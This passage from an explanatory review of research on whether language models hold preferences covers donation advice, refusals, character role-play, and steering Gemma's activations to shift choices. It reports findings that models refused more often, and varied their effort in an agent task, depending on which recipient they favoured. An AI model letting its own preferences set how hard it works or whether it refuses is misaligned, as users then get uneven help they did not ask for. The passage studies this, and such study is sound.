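The donation advice is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest, because asking where a user should donate is close to asking which entity the model prefers. The refusals are stronger evidence, since nobody asked the models to refuse more often for entities they ranked low. *Value Leakage* (2026) also reports that models' persistence in an agent task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. But that analysis excludes refusals, so the runs it compares may be more representative for some recipients than for others.

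Effort may be too strict a test of preference. A person who prefers one charity to another doesn't necessarily translate better when the preferred charity would benefit.

#### The samples show only a character

A third view is that the preferences belong to a character the model writes, usually a helpful assistant, rather than to the model. The reversal under Gilg and colleagues' evil prompt supports this, as does the jump in Opus 4's wellbeing score when the format changed. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a common set of preferences underlying the different characters and found no clear evidence of one.

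They did find that characters with very different tastes share some of the internal processing behind their choices. They identified a direction in Gemma's internal activations that predicted the default assistant's choices. Then, while the model played six different characters, they added this direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. On average, the characters chose a given task from about 5% to 95% of the time, depending on the sign and strength of the change.

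Tagliabue and Dung suggest that if models were only playing roles, they should behave fairly incoherently across situations, so the match between stated interests and room choices is some evidence against the role-playing view. They concede that the view is flexible enough to fit their results. A model could play the same role in both settings, and post-training aims to make the assistant character consistent.

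Predicting behaviour often doesn't require knowing whether the preference belongs to the model or to the character. If the assistant character picks charity A in 60% of conversations, users will see that split either way. The distinction matters when a prompt changes the character, because a preference measured in the default assistant may disappear or reverse.
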